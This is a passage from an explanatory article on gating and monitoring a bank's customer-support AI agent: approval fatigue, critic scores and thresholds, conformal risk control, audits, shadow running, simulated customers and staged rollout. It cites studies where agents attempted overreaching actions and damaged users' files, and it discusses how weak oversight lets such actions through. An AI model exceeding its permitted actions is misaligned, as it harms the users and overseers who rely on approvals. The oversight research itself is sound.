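The questions were hard, and people answering alone in a preliminary test got just under half right. Operators know their procedures, so they should be harder to mislead. But an operator who approves a transfer may never learn whether it was correct, so experience with the copilot may not teach them when to doubt it.

### Approval fatigue

Another problem is that people who must approve action after action stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

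Tests that include requests people should refuse are more informative. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that participants who reviewed an agent's requests as it worked approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40.3%. Hyrax, a software website, reports a worse result from Anthropic's tests, in which people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used its data to argue for a product that replaces most permission requests with an automatic check, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

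The content of an approval request matters as well as the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents on users' computers and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request displayed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. A bank's operator has an advantage because he can read a proposed message in full before it goes out.

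Reviewers do not approve everything. T-Tech's operators rejected almost half of the proposed messages, including many good ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with people from the military academy at West Point and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that did find automation bias used crowdworkers with no stake in the outcome.

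Operators who approve more may still be watching closely. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run longer without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so a rising acceptance rate alone is poor evidence that operators have come to trust the agent.

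T-Tech's annotators examined only rejections, so it is unknown how often operators approve bad suggestions. This could matter because engineers later train the critic on accepted clicks as examples of correct actions. Of 1,000 proposed clicks, operators would accept about 867 and reject 133. If 37.2% of those rejections were needless, the other 83 or so stopped wrong clicks. If operators catch 80% of wrong clicks, they would have accepted another 21, or about 2% of all accepted clicks. If they catch only half, they would have accepted 83, or nearly 10%.

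T-Tech could narrow this range by having annotators also review a sample of accepted suggestions. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators classified text themselves before they saw the model's answer. A bank could likewise hide the agent's proposal in a small random share of cases until the operator has acted. Handling those cases would take as long as it did before the copilot, but the bank would learn how often the agent agrees with an operator who hasn't seen its proposal.

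### Richer feedback at Airbnb

Accepting or rejecting a suggestion conveys very little about the reason. Borovkov and colleagues recommend graded answers, such as "acceptable with minor edits" or "missing verification". Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a trial at Airbnb that collected feedback of this sort during live support work. (The "agent" of the title is the human employee.) Airbnb's system finds relevant documents and drafts a reply from them, but it does not operate other software. Forty operators used it on more than 5,000 cases and gave four kinds of feedback:

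- They saw two draft replies in random order and marked which was better, and by how much.
- They recorded whether they would use a draft, and explained why in their own words.
- They rated the documents on which the drafts relied.
- They named any information that was missing.

The last kind lets an operator add a policy that he knows about but the system did not find. Accept-or-reject feedback, as used at T-Tech, does not show whether the model reasoned badly or lacked the facts when an operator rejects a suggestion.

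The table compares Airbnb's system before the trial with versions trained on labels from live work and on labels that staff had produced offline, in spreadsheets and a labelling tool.

| Measure | Before | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
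| Overlap with the documents a human cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Operators also used the drafts 4.5% more often than before. Zhao and colleagues report that an update, which had taken three months with offline labels, took only weeks with the new process.

Live labels did better on every measure, but offline labels alone produced 40% to 70% of each gain. The comparison also favours the live labels, because the test cases came from the same live trial. The faster updates may be the more valuable result for a company whose policies change often.

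Preference training worked at Airbnb but not at T-Tech. Zhao and colleagues used ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary supervised training, and half of their training examples were older ones. Their operators compared two replies directly, so the team did not have to infer preference pairs from overrides. The model also only wrote text, so it could not learn to favour one command over another.

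Even so, operators' preferences alone were an imperfect guide. Training on the replies they preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but made citations less accurate. When the team kept only preferred replies that operators had also chosen to use, helpfulness was lower, at 0.718, but citations were more accurate than at the start.

Each of the four steps in the richer feedback took a median of one to two minutes, but some took much longer. Without the extreme values, the averages add up to about ten minutes per case, or nearly two hours a day at the operators' usual eleven cases. Zhao and colleagues report that these operators still stayed as productive as those who gave no feedback, but warn that the work could become tiring over a longer period than their short trial.

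Airbnb's team tested, on about 2,000 cases, whether operators could give their feedback after the conversation. This matters for a bank because its customers wait in a chat, whereas Airbnb's operators had hours to answer each message. For the first three kinds of feedback, the delay made almost no difference to quality. For missing information, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the labels operators gave immediately but only 63.9% of the delayed ones. A bank's operator could therefore explain after the chat why he rewrote a message, but he should report an outage he heard about by phone while he is still handling the case.

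## Deciding which actions run without approval

In selective automation, engineers use operators' accept and override decisions from copilot mode to choose which critical actions the agent may take without approval. This applies a general technique called **selective prediction**, in which a model answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a rejection rule that Chow published in 1970.

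### A score and a threshold

Let $c(s,a)$ be the score for a proposed action $a$ in state $s$. A gate with threshold τ then has

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P(c \ge \tau), \qquad \text{error}(\tau) = P(a \text{ is wrong} \mid c \ge \tau).$$

**Precision** is one minus this error, or the share of executed actions that are correct. Raising τ never increases coverage. It reduces error if the score tends to rank correct actions above incorrect ones. Engineers can plot error against coverage to see how many mistakes to expect at each level of automation.

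A score can be accurate as a probability and still be useless for deciding which actions run without approval. If 80% of an agent's actions are right, a score of 0.8 for every action matches the true frequency, but no threshold can separate the right actions from the wrong ones. A score that is far too high everywhere can still work if it ranks actions well, because engineers can raise the threshold τ.

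### T-Tech's critic

The easiest score to obtain is the policy's own confidence in the action it proposes. T-Tech used this as a baseline and trained a separate critic to improve on it. The critic is a copy of the policy, although one passage of the paper suggests it is a fresh copy of Qwen2.5. It receives the same state as the policy, followed by the proposed action, and outputs a single token, "accept" or "reject". The probability of "accept" is the score. Borovkov and colleagues found this more stable than adding a new output layer for classification.

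The table compares the two scores on held-out operator decisions, in per cent. Recall is the share of acceptable actions that the gate lets through, and F1 combines precision and recall.

| Score | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own confidence | 70.84 | 73.43 | 70.96 |
| Trained critic | 74.68 | 73.53 | 73.99 |

If the reported figures are accurate, operators would have rejected about 25 of every 100 actions the critic approved, compared with 29 for the baseline. That is a modest gain for adding a second seven-billion-parameter model, and the paper gives neither the test set's size nor a confidence interval.

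The reported precision, recall and F1 are probably averages, either over "accept" and "reject" or over several slices. For a single class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which would be 74.10 for the critic and 72.11 for the baseline, but the reported F1 scores are lower. If the figures average the two classes, 74.68% is not the share of approved actions that operators would accept.

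T-Tech gives 0.9 as an example of a precision target, well above either result. A higher threshold could reach it, but Borovkov and colleagues publish no curve of precision against coverage. At 90% precision, a critic would be very useful if it passed half of all critical actions, but hardly worth running if it passed only 5%. The paper also doesn't report the acceptance rate in the test set. Operators accept about 87% of the agent's clicks but only 51% of its messages, so 75% precision would be poor for clicks and impressive for messages.

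The critic scores critical actions only, so it can catch a wrongly opened procedure only through the message or consequential click that follows.

### Setting the threshold

T-Tech requires that operators would accept a target share of the actions that pass the gate. In a hypothetical example, engineers have 1,000 critical actions from copilot mode that they kept out of the critic's training. They try several thresholds and, for each one, count how many of the passing actions operators accepted.

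| τ | Actions passed | Acceptable | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 700 | 602 | 86% | 83–88% |
| 0.80 | 550 | 490 | 89% | 86–91% |
| 0.85 | 450 | 414 | 92% | 89–94% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 285 | 95% | 92–97% |

A threshold of τ = 0.85 appears to meet the 90% precision target, with 92% precision and 45% coverage, but the interval for precision starts just below 90%, so the true precision may miss the target. The engineers can raise τ to 0.90 and automate a third fewer actions, or collect about twice as many held-out actions and see whether the result holds.

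The average also hides poorer results among the lowest-confidence actions that pass. Of the 150 actions between the 0.85 and 0.90 thresholds, 129 (86%) were acceptable, which is below the target even though the gate as a whole meets it.

Measuring precision across all types of action together can hide low precision on one type. If the gate passes 900 clicks with 95% precision and 100 messages with 50% precision, the overall figure is 90.5%. The system meets its target even though half of its messages are bad. Borovkov and colleagues allow separate thresholds for actions of different importance, which would prevent this if engineers also check the target for each group.

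Testing many thresholds on the same data raises the chance of choosing one that performed well only by chance. T-Tech does not try many alternatives when it refines the threshold during the trial period. The trial is more informative than the held-out data because mistakes that pass the gate during the trial remain in the states that the agent and the critic see.

### From actions to whole cases

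The share of cases handled correctly can be much lower than the precision per action. If a case has five critical actions and errors are independent, a gate with 90% precision per action gets all five right in about 59% of cases ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). Getting all five right in 90% of cases would require a precision of about 98% per action.

Coverage shrinks in the same way. If each critical action had an independent 45% chance of passing the gate, only about 2% of cases with five such actions would run without an operator. In practice, easy cases probably pass at every step and hard ones stop repeatedly, so a larger share would run from end to end.

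Lin and colleagues show that multiplying the confidences of individual steps can give a badly wrong estimate of a task's chance of success. Suppose a single flip of a fair coin decides both steps of a two-step task. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 per step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying gives 0.25. With these same per-step scores, the task succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

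If a case involves five actions that are each 90% precise, the share of cases without a mistake can be anywhere from 50%, if no two mistakes occur in the same case, to 90%, if mistakes always occur together. When one mistake makes another more likely, multiplying the five precisions underestimates this share. Lin and colleagues found a small positive correlation between step errors in only one of four conditions in an experiment with chained questions, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Engineers can instead count correct cases directly during T-Tech's trial period, when an operator reviews each case before it closes.

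Handoffs also change the arithmetic, since they interrupt the agent's run. Under the quadratic bound, an agent working alone can lose up to $\varepsilon T^2$. Now imagine that a human returns the case to a normal state, one that operators' recordings cover, every $k$ steps. A mistake can then spoil at most $k$ steps instead of all that remain. With $\varepsilon_t$ as the error rate at step $t$ and $\varepsilon$ as the average,

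$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\, k \;=\; \varepsilon T k.$$

For a 50-step task with a 1% error rate ($\varepsilon$), the worst case falls from 25 lost steps to 2.5 if a human intervenes every five steps. The gate should also lower $\varepsilon$, because the agent no longer takes doubtful actions on its own.

Real handoffs fall short of this ideal. They happen when the score is low, so an agent that is confidently wrong may go much longer than $k$ steps without one. An operator who takes over for a single click may overlook a mistake from four steps earlier. And once a customer has read a wrong message, the operator can't undo it. The calculation supports frequent handoffs only if the operator checks the whole case, not just the proposed action.

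### What conformal methods guarantee

The 95% interval in the calibration example describes the uncertainty but does not say which threshold to choose. **Conformal risk control** is a rule for choosing one with a guarantee attached. Let the loss $L_i(\tau)$ be 1 if the gate would execute action $i$ and the action is wrong, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ labelled actions and a tolerated risk α, the rule picks the smallest τ for which

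$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha.$$

The extra 1 allows for the worst outcome on the next, unseen action. If that action is equally likely to have been any of the $n+1$, its expected loss is at most α. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves this for bounded losses in general.

In the invented data, the gate executes 60 wrong actions at τ = 0.80 and 36 at τ = 0.85. With α = 0.05, the rule rejects 0.80, since 61/1,001 is about 6.1%, and permits 0.85, since 37/1,001 is about 3.7%.

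The 5% limit applies to all proposed actions, including those sent to an operator. If the gate executes only 45% of them, up to 11% of the executed actions could be wrong without exceeding the limit. A bank that wants 90% precision therefore needs a different loss. However, the theorem requires a loss that never increases as τ rises, and a loss based on precision can increase, because a slightly higher threshold may remove several correct actions and no wrong ones.

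Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the standard method can fail arbitrarily badly for such losses, and proves a corrected guarantee. Under this guarantee, precision is at least $1 - \alpha - \beta$, where β reflects how much the procedure's result changes when one labelled example is left out. If the chosen threshold hardly moves, β is small.

He tested this on image classification with 1,000 labelled images and a target of 90%. The estimated β was only 0.006. Average precision was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. An older method, Learn-then-Test, was much more conservative, so the classifier answered less often. The correction stays small when the score ranks examples well, so a critic that ranks poorly would benefit less from this result. Searching over more thresholds also loosens the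 guarantee, but slowly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the added risk grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds and shrinks as the labelled data increase.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the expected loss in this guarantee is an average over both the new case and the calibration data. If many banks calibrated a gate this way, their average risk would stay below α, but an individual bank could draw an unlucky calibration sample and exceed α for months. Learn-then-Test is more cautious, but its guarantee is closer to what a single bank needs. In Angelopoulos's experiments, the chosen threshold met the risk limit with a probability of at least 90%.

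All these methods also assume that the labelled examples and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that this assumption may fail in practice, and it does in support work. Actions from the same chat resemble each other, so 450 actions from 150 chats carry less information than 450 unrelated ones, and the interval in the calibration table is too narrow. Sampling whole cases would fix that. A new procedure or an outage changes the work, and more old data cannot correct for that. The gate also changes which states the agent reaches, because it lets through mistakes that operators used to block. A conformal threshold is a sound way to use copilot data, but its guarantee covers only the conditions under which engineers collected the data, and automation changes those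 conditions.

### How well agents predict their own failures

A threshold is only as useful as the score it is applied to. T-Tech's critic estimates whether an operator would accept the next action. Other researchers train agents to predict whether the whole task will succeed, because an action may be sensible even when the attempt can no longer succeed.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters state its confidence in eventual success after each action. In training, each statement earned a reward of

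$$1 - (c - Y)^2,$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The expected reward is highest when $c$ equals the true probability of success, so neither bluffing nor false modesty pays.

He first trained and tested the model on recorded runs in three simulated environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a step from a successful run scores higher than a step from a failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

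| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

Training clearly helped, but in two of the three environments, a formula based only on the step number and how much the model had written was a better predictor than the model's own confidence. Failed runs probably tend to last longer, so a late step is itself a bad sign. When Hathidara removed the influence of step number and length, the trained confidence still scored between 0.626 and 0.811, so the model had learned something beyond those two factors.

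He then trained the agent live on ALFWorld, where it succeeded in about 20% of attempts. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after, depending on the reward version. That is about three times the average but far below the 90% a bank might require. Raising the confidence threshold would not reliably help, because success did not consistently increase with confidence within this top tenth.

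The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Hathidara attributes much of this to the agent learning that it usually fails. The agent's mean confidence dropped from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and only 5.7% of all steps were part of successful attempts.

The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It did not get detectably better at telling good attempts at the same ALFWorld task from bad ones, although it improved somewhat at this in the first steps of TextWorld. For a bank, such a score would be more useful for deciding which cases to give the agent than for stopping a particular click. The live evidence comes from simulated environments and mostly from one small model, with a single training run for each version of the reward.

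A policy's own token probabilities, which T-Tech's baseline uses, can become misleading after training. In the study, they predicted success better than the stated confidence did before training. Afterwards, their AUROC was 0.40 on TextWorld and 0.43 on WebShop, below chance, because the model was now most certain of its wording in runs that failed. Engineers who rely on these probabilities should recheck them after every round of fine-tuning.

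Lin and colleagues got similarly discouraging results with four models and runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps could also hide overconfidence late in a run, although much of the apparent effect came from the few runs that lasted that long.

Using the history of the whole run may give better estimates. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) criticises existing methods for typically judging an agent by its final action alone, and proposes a score based on the complete trajectory. According to Lin and colleagues, this approach worked on eight benchmarks and transferred to new domains. It is better suited to deciding whether to close a case, when most of the trajectory is available, than to gating the second action, when there is much less history to use.

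### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

The critic forwards low-scoring actions to an operator, which Borovkov and colleagues count among their protections against unfamiliar situations. This works only if the critic gives low scores in those situations. A critic trained on last month's decisions may give a high score to an action that was right under last month's procedure, even if the procedure has since changed. The critic also shares most of its training with the policy, so the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

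The critic also cannot make up for facts missing from the state, such as an outage that nobody has posted. It can only estimate how often the proposed action is right in cases that look like the current one.

Guarding against such errors requires checks that do not depend on the score. T-Tech has several. Validation rules detect unrecognized interface elements, and fixed procedures take over when the agent starts to loop or departs from the expected order of the process. The team keeps slices with few recorded examples in copilot mode because it thinks the critic may be unreliable there. These measures catch unfamiliar screens and unusual sequences of actions, but they are less likely to catch an ordinary-looking message about a rule that changed the day before. Somebody therefore has to tell the engineers about policy changes before the agent encounters them.

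### Labels after automation begins

Once the gate opens, operators judge only the critical actions that scored below τ, so the engineers get no new labels for the actions that run without approval. They can't measure the gate's precision from the labels they do get, and a critic retrained on those labels would learn mostly from doubtful actions. Counting every unreviewed action as correct would be worse, because the critic would then learn from its own approvals.

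*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) notes that labelled runs are costly to collect and become outdated as agents, models and tools change. It proposes estimating confidence from a single run, without labelled training data. This method could replace a trained critic, but a company would still need labels to check the estimates.

Random audits estimate the gate's precision, the share of passed actions that operators would accept. The gate sends a small random sample of the actions it passes to an operator, who decides before anything reaches the customer. Suppose the gate passes 10,000 actions a week and operators audit 2% of them. If they accept 184 of the 200, the estimated precision is 92%, with a confidence interval of about 87% to 95%. After four weeks at the same rate, the interval narrows to about 90% to 94%. A sudden fall to 70% would show up within a week, but a slow decline of two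 points could take months to detect.

The audit has to sample at random from the actions that passed the gate, taking one in every 50. If operators instead pick the cases that look suspicious, they will find more mistakes but will not learn how often mistakes occur. When engineers add the audited actions to the critic's training data, they should give each one a weight of 50, since it represents 50 actions that passed the gate. To limit automation bias, operators should not know that the actions they audit have already passed.

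T-Tech's evaluators score the quality of randomly sampled finished chats. This is a useful check on outcomes, but a critic learns from labels on individual actions, which a score for a whole chat doesn't provide.

### Thresholds that depend on the harm

A score of 0.95 means the same chance of error whether the agent is about to ask a question or replace a phone number, but the consequences are very different. Let $C$ be the cost of a wrong action, $q$ the cost of an operator's time, $p$ the probability that the agent's action is right and $h$ the probability that the operator's would be. The agent should act alone when its expected loss is no larger than the cost of asking:

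$$(1-p)\,C \;\le\; (1-h)\,C + q, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \;\ge\; h - \frac{q}{C}.$$

This is a simple form of what Lin and colleagues call learning to defer. In an example with invented figures, asking an operator takes one minute of work, and we also measure the harm of a mistake in minutes.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Threshold if operators never err | Threshold if operators err 2% of the time |
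|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 5 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Close the chat | 20 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Replace a phone number | 200 | 0.995 | 0.975 |

The operator's own error rate matters most for the severe action. If the operator would get it right 98% of the time, there is little reason to require 99.5% accuracy from the agent. However, the calculation treats the confidence score as a true probability, so the score must match how often the agent is right, not just rank actions correctly.

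High thresholds are also hard to verify. To claim with 95% confidence that an action is right more than 99.5% of the time, engineers need about 600 reviewed examples in a row without a mistake. A rare request may not come up that often in a year. For rare actions with severe consequences, it is more practical to require approval whatever the score. Lin and colleagues describe a similar approach called capability gating, which withholds whole classes of irreversible operations from the agent in advance. They argue that a coarse but reliable limit can contain the worst harm when the finer confidence estimates are wrong.

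The engineers have to assign these limits to individual buttons rather than to types of command. They should also consider whether an action can be undone, separately from how much harm it could do. An operator can correct more of a case before an irreversible step, so a handoff just before "Replace number" is more useful than one just after it, even if the risk of failure looks the same.

A high-risk case also does not always need an operator. Lin and colleagues note that two cases can be equally likely to fail while only one of them is easy to rescue. When the customer with three phone numbers wrote "the other one", the agent couldn't tell which number she meant, and an operator reading the same chat might have had to guess as well. Because she knows the answer, the agent could ask her and keep the case.

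## Moving up a stage, monitoring and falling back

Engineers set the first threshold using cases in which operators blocked the agent's bad messages, so it is based on little evidence about what happens when such messages are sent. Before letting the agent act alone, engineers can test it in four ways, which differ mainly in who responds to its actions.

| Test | Who responds to the agent's actions | What remains unknown |
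|---|---|---|
| Replay of logs | Nobody, since the recording cannot change | How a case continues after the agent's own mistake |
| Shadow running | Nobody, since an operator handles the case | How a case continues after the agent's own mistake |
| Simulated customers | A language model | How real customers and the bank's software would respond |
| Small share of traffic | Real customers | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |

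### Replay and shadow running

In replay, engineers give the agent states from finished cases and compare its choices with the operator's. In **shadow running**, the agent receives live cases and chooses an action at each step, but the software only records its choices while an operator does the work.

Shadow running can expose problems that replay hides. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI systems that help run online services, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) note that replay "retains hindsight". For example, if engineers export the eSIM customer's record after her case closes, it may already list the number she asked for. A live case contains only what is known at that moment. Shadow running also puts the software under a realistic load. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that copies of live requests arrive in real batch sizes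 and lengths, which a fixed set of test prompts does not reproduce.

Shadow running also avoids the automation bias of copilot mode, because operators never see the agent's proposals. But like any comparison with a single recorded action, it counts valid alternatives as errors unless someone reviews the disagreements.

Neither test measures how the world reacts to the agent's own actions. Suppose the shadow agent would have sent the eSIM customer its message about delivering a new SIM card. The operator asks the right question instead, the customer answers "eSIM", and the agent's next state contains the operator's question, not its own mistake. Even if the agent matched operators for months in shadow running, nobody would learn whether it can recover from a bad message. Both tests estimate the error rate only in the expert's states, and under the quadratic bound, a low rate in those states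 still allows heavy losses over a long task.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests shadow running first for high-risk uses of language models in clinical software, because nobody acts on the output, so patients face no risk.

### GitHub's ladder

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for automated workflows that act on code repositories, adds a step in which the agent's actions take effect somewhere harmless. A workflow climbs four rungs:

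1. In report-only mode, it makes no changes.
2. In staged mode, it previews the changes it would make.
3. In "shadow evaluation", it makes real changes to a target outside production, such as a separate repository.
4. In production, it changes the live repository.

GitHub's "shadow evaluation" differs from shadow running, in which the agent changes nothing. According to the guide, a preview is usually enough when the main worry is the quality of the decisions. The third rung tests whether the changes themselves work, and can reveal problems such as two runs editing the same item at once or a missing permission. A bank could similarly use a test copy of its phone system to check that clicking "Replace number" changes the right line.

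The guide also recommends saving each prediction when the workflow makes it, rather than reconstructing it from logs later. It also recommends recording who made each later correction, because not every edit is reliable evidence of a mistake. At T-Tech, for example, more than a third of the suggestions that operators rejected were acceptable.

To see how a conversation develops after the agent's own messages without involving real people, a team has to simulate the customers, because it can't copy them the way it can copy a repository.

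### Simulated customers at Nubank

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, tests its support agents this way. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank uses Snowglobe, a commercial simulator, to test an agent that answers questions about card deliveries and its successor, which handles a wider range of card requests. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

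Snowglobe starts from a description of the agent and its tools, and can also use past conversations. It plans a range of requests and writing styles, then creates a persona for each conversation, with a goal and invented account data. A language model playing the persona writes each message in response to the agent's previous one, so a misleading answer changes what the persona asks next. The conversation ends when the persona reaches its goal, the goal becomes unreachable, or the conversation reaches a length limit.

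The agent also needs data from the bank's systems. When it calls a tool, for example to look up where a card is, Snowglobe intercepts the call and returns an invented result in the correct format. Alcobaça and colleagues call this mocking at the tool boundary. Each result must agree with earlier ones, so a card that was in transit a minute ago cannot be at the customer's door without a reason. The agent makes its own decisions and sees plausible results, but because the real tools never run, the simulation cannot show whether they work, how quickly they respond or what side effects they have.

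The team checked the simulator using four versions of the card-delivery agent that had already served customers. For each version, they took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones. A language model then judged every conversation on five points, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data. The table gives the average failure rate in per cent. The last column comes from a simpler simulator without Snowglobe's planning, in which one model played the customer and another invented the tool results.

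| Agent version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8 | 33.1 | 45.3 |
| 2 | 43.7 | 55.6 | 43.2 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 33.8 | 37.9 |
| 4 | 29.7 | 30.3 | 45.7 |

Snowglobe identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The simple simulator ranked the best version last. Snowglobe's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones, and their rank agreement (Kendall's τ) was 0.67, which means Snowglobe put five of the six pairs in the right order. Alcobaça and colleagues call this a high correlation, but with only four versions, a random ranking would put at least five pairs in the right order one time in six.

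The simulation ranked the versions more accurately than it estimated the differences between them. In simulation, version 2 failed 22.5 percentage points more often than version 1, but with real customers the gap was only 2.9 points. The judge was also fallible. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Nubank paper, reports that it matched human labels between 73% and 89% of the time on four of the five points.

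The simulated customers also wrote far too much. They typed a median of 111 words and sent a median of six messages per conversation, compared with 19 words and three messages for real customers. An agent that handles long explanations well may still struggle with a customer who writes only "card??".

Other research on simulated customers has found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 simulators and found that simulated users made the tasks easier, which inflated agents' success rates. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulations overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Success rates in simulation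 therefore predict live performance poorly. It is safer to compare two versions under the same simulator, which is how Nubank uses simulation.

### The live result

For the newer card-management agent, the team used simulation to look for versions that made fewer unnecessary transfers to human staff. The first version made unnecessary transfers in 22.4% of simulated conversations. The next three had higher rates, between 28.8% and 34.0%. For the fifth, the team revised the prompt using simulated examples, and the rate fell to 16.0%.

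Nubank then ran a live A/B test that split customers between the card-management agent and the older card-delivery agent. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human was 4.90 percentage points higher with the card-management agent (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 5.71). Customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage of people who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would advise against it, was 36.69 points higher (32.81 to 40.57).

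The paper's abstract credits this gain to "simulation-guided iteration", but the test does not isolate the effect of simulation. The new agent also handled more kinds of request than the old one, and the team had rewritten its prompts. To measure the effect of simulation, Nubank would have needed a second card-management agent developed without it. The three rejected versions were never tested with customers, so nobody knows whether the team was right to reject them based on simulation.

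A later test changed fewer things at once. The team ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 configurations of openly available models and chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In simulation, it left fewer conversations incomplete than the existing GPT-5.2 agent, but it failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.2. The team improved the prompt to reduce this fault before the live test. With real customers, the new model raised the share of sessions completed without a human by 8.82 percentage points, with no statistically significant change in satisfaction. This test is better evidence for screening models in simulation than the earlier test's larger satisfaction gain, because the team found a serious weakness before it could harm customers.

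Alcobaça and colleagues also report that development became 4.8 times faster, taking 4.4 days per version instead of 21.2. But Nubank tested the ten versions in the slower cycle on customers, while most of the five versions in the faster cycle only had to pass simulation.

### A small share of traffic

A team can settle how customers react to a new version only by testing it on them. A **canary release** gives the new version a small share of live traffic and compares its results with those of the existing system. Gupta and colleagues launched each variant of Nubank's card-delivery agent at 1% of traffic and raised the share later. Variants that failed less often in offline tests generally had higher satisfaction scores. The two with the largest offline improvements, of about 20 to 25 percentage points, gained 37 points in satisfaction, while one that had hardly improved offline gained almost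 nothing. The team had already dropped unpromising variants, so this pattern covers only those that looked good enough to try.

A canary limits how many people a fault can reach but does not protect the people it reaches. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that restoring the old configuration does not undo irreversible effects outside the system. The paper calls for a stopping condition set in advance and a person with explicit authority to stop the trial. For agents that change records, it suggests that shadow running or human approval may be more suitable than live execution.

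According to Zhao, Qian and colleagues, a team should never claim more than its most demanding test has shown. They audited 22 language-model systems for running online services and found only two that could make changes, rather than just advise people or read data. Neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in production.

### T-Tech's calibration period

T-Tech's last test, which Borovkov and colleagues call calibration, also uses real customers. During this trial period, an operator reviews every case before it closes. The operator either approves the closing or rejects it, repairs earlier mistakes and finishes any missing work. The engineers track how often operators reject closings, how often they make repairs, and a running estimate of the precision of critical actions.

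Calibration is the first stage in which the agent's critical mistakes take effect without human approval. If the gate passes the message about delivery, the customer reads it and replies "What delivery?", which adds a state to the log that copilot mode had prevented. The operator's repair can then teach the policy how to recover. But the review comes too late to stop the message, and a customer whose number the agent wrongly replaced may lose service until the operator notices.

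Once the agent closes cases reliably enough, closing can also run without approval, so a whole case can pass without any operator seeing it. The paper's method section allows critic-approved messages to be sent without operator approval, but its ethical statement does not, and this conflict matters most at this point. The limitations section agrees with the ethical statement, since it describes automation as restricted to low-risk actions.

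T-Tech's own results are easier to reconcile with the method section. The paper reports that 45% of sessions in automation mode finish without an operator, and nearly every support case includes a message to the customer. The bank's procedures contain ready-made messages, so the agent might complete some of these cases without composing any text, but probably not all of them. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the system, because operators accepted only about half of the messages the agent proposed in copilot mode.

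### How many clean cases justify promotion

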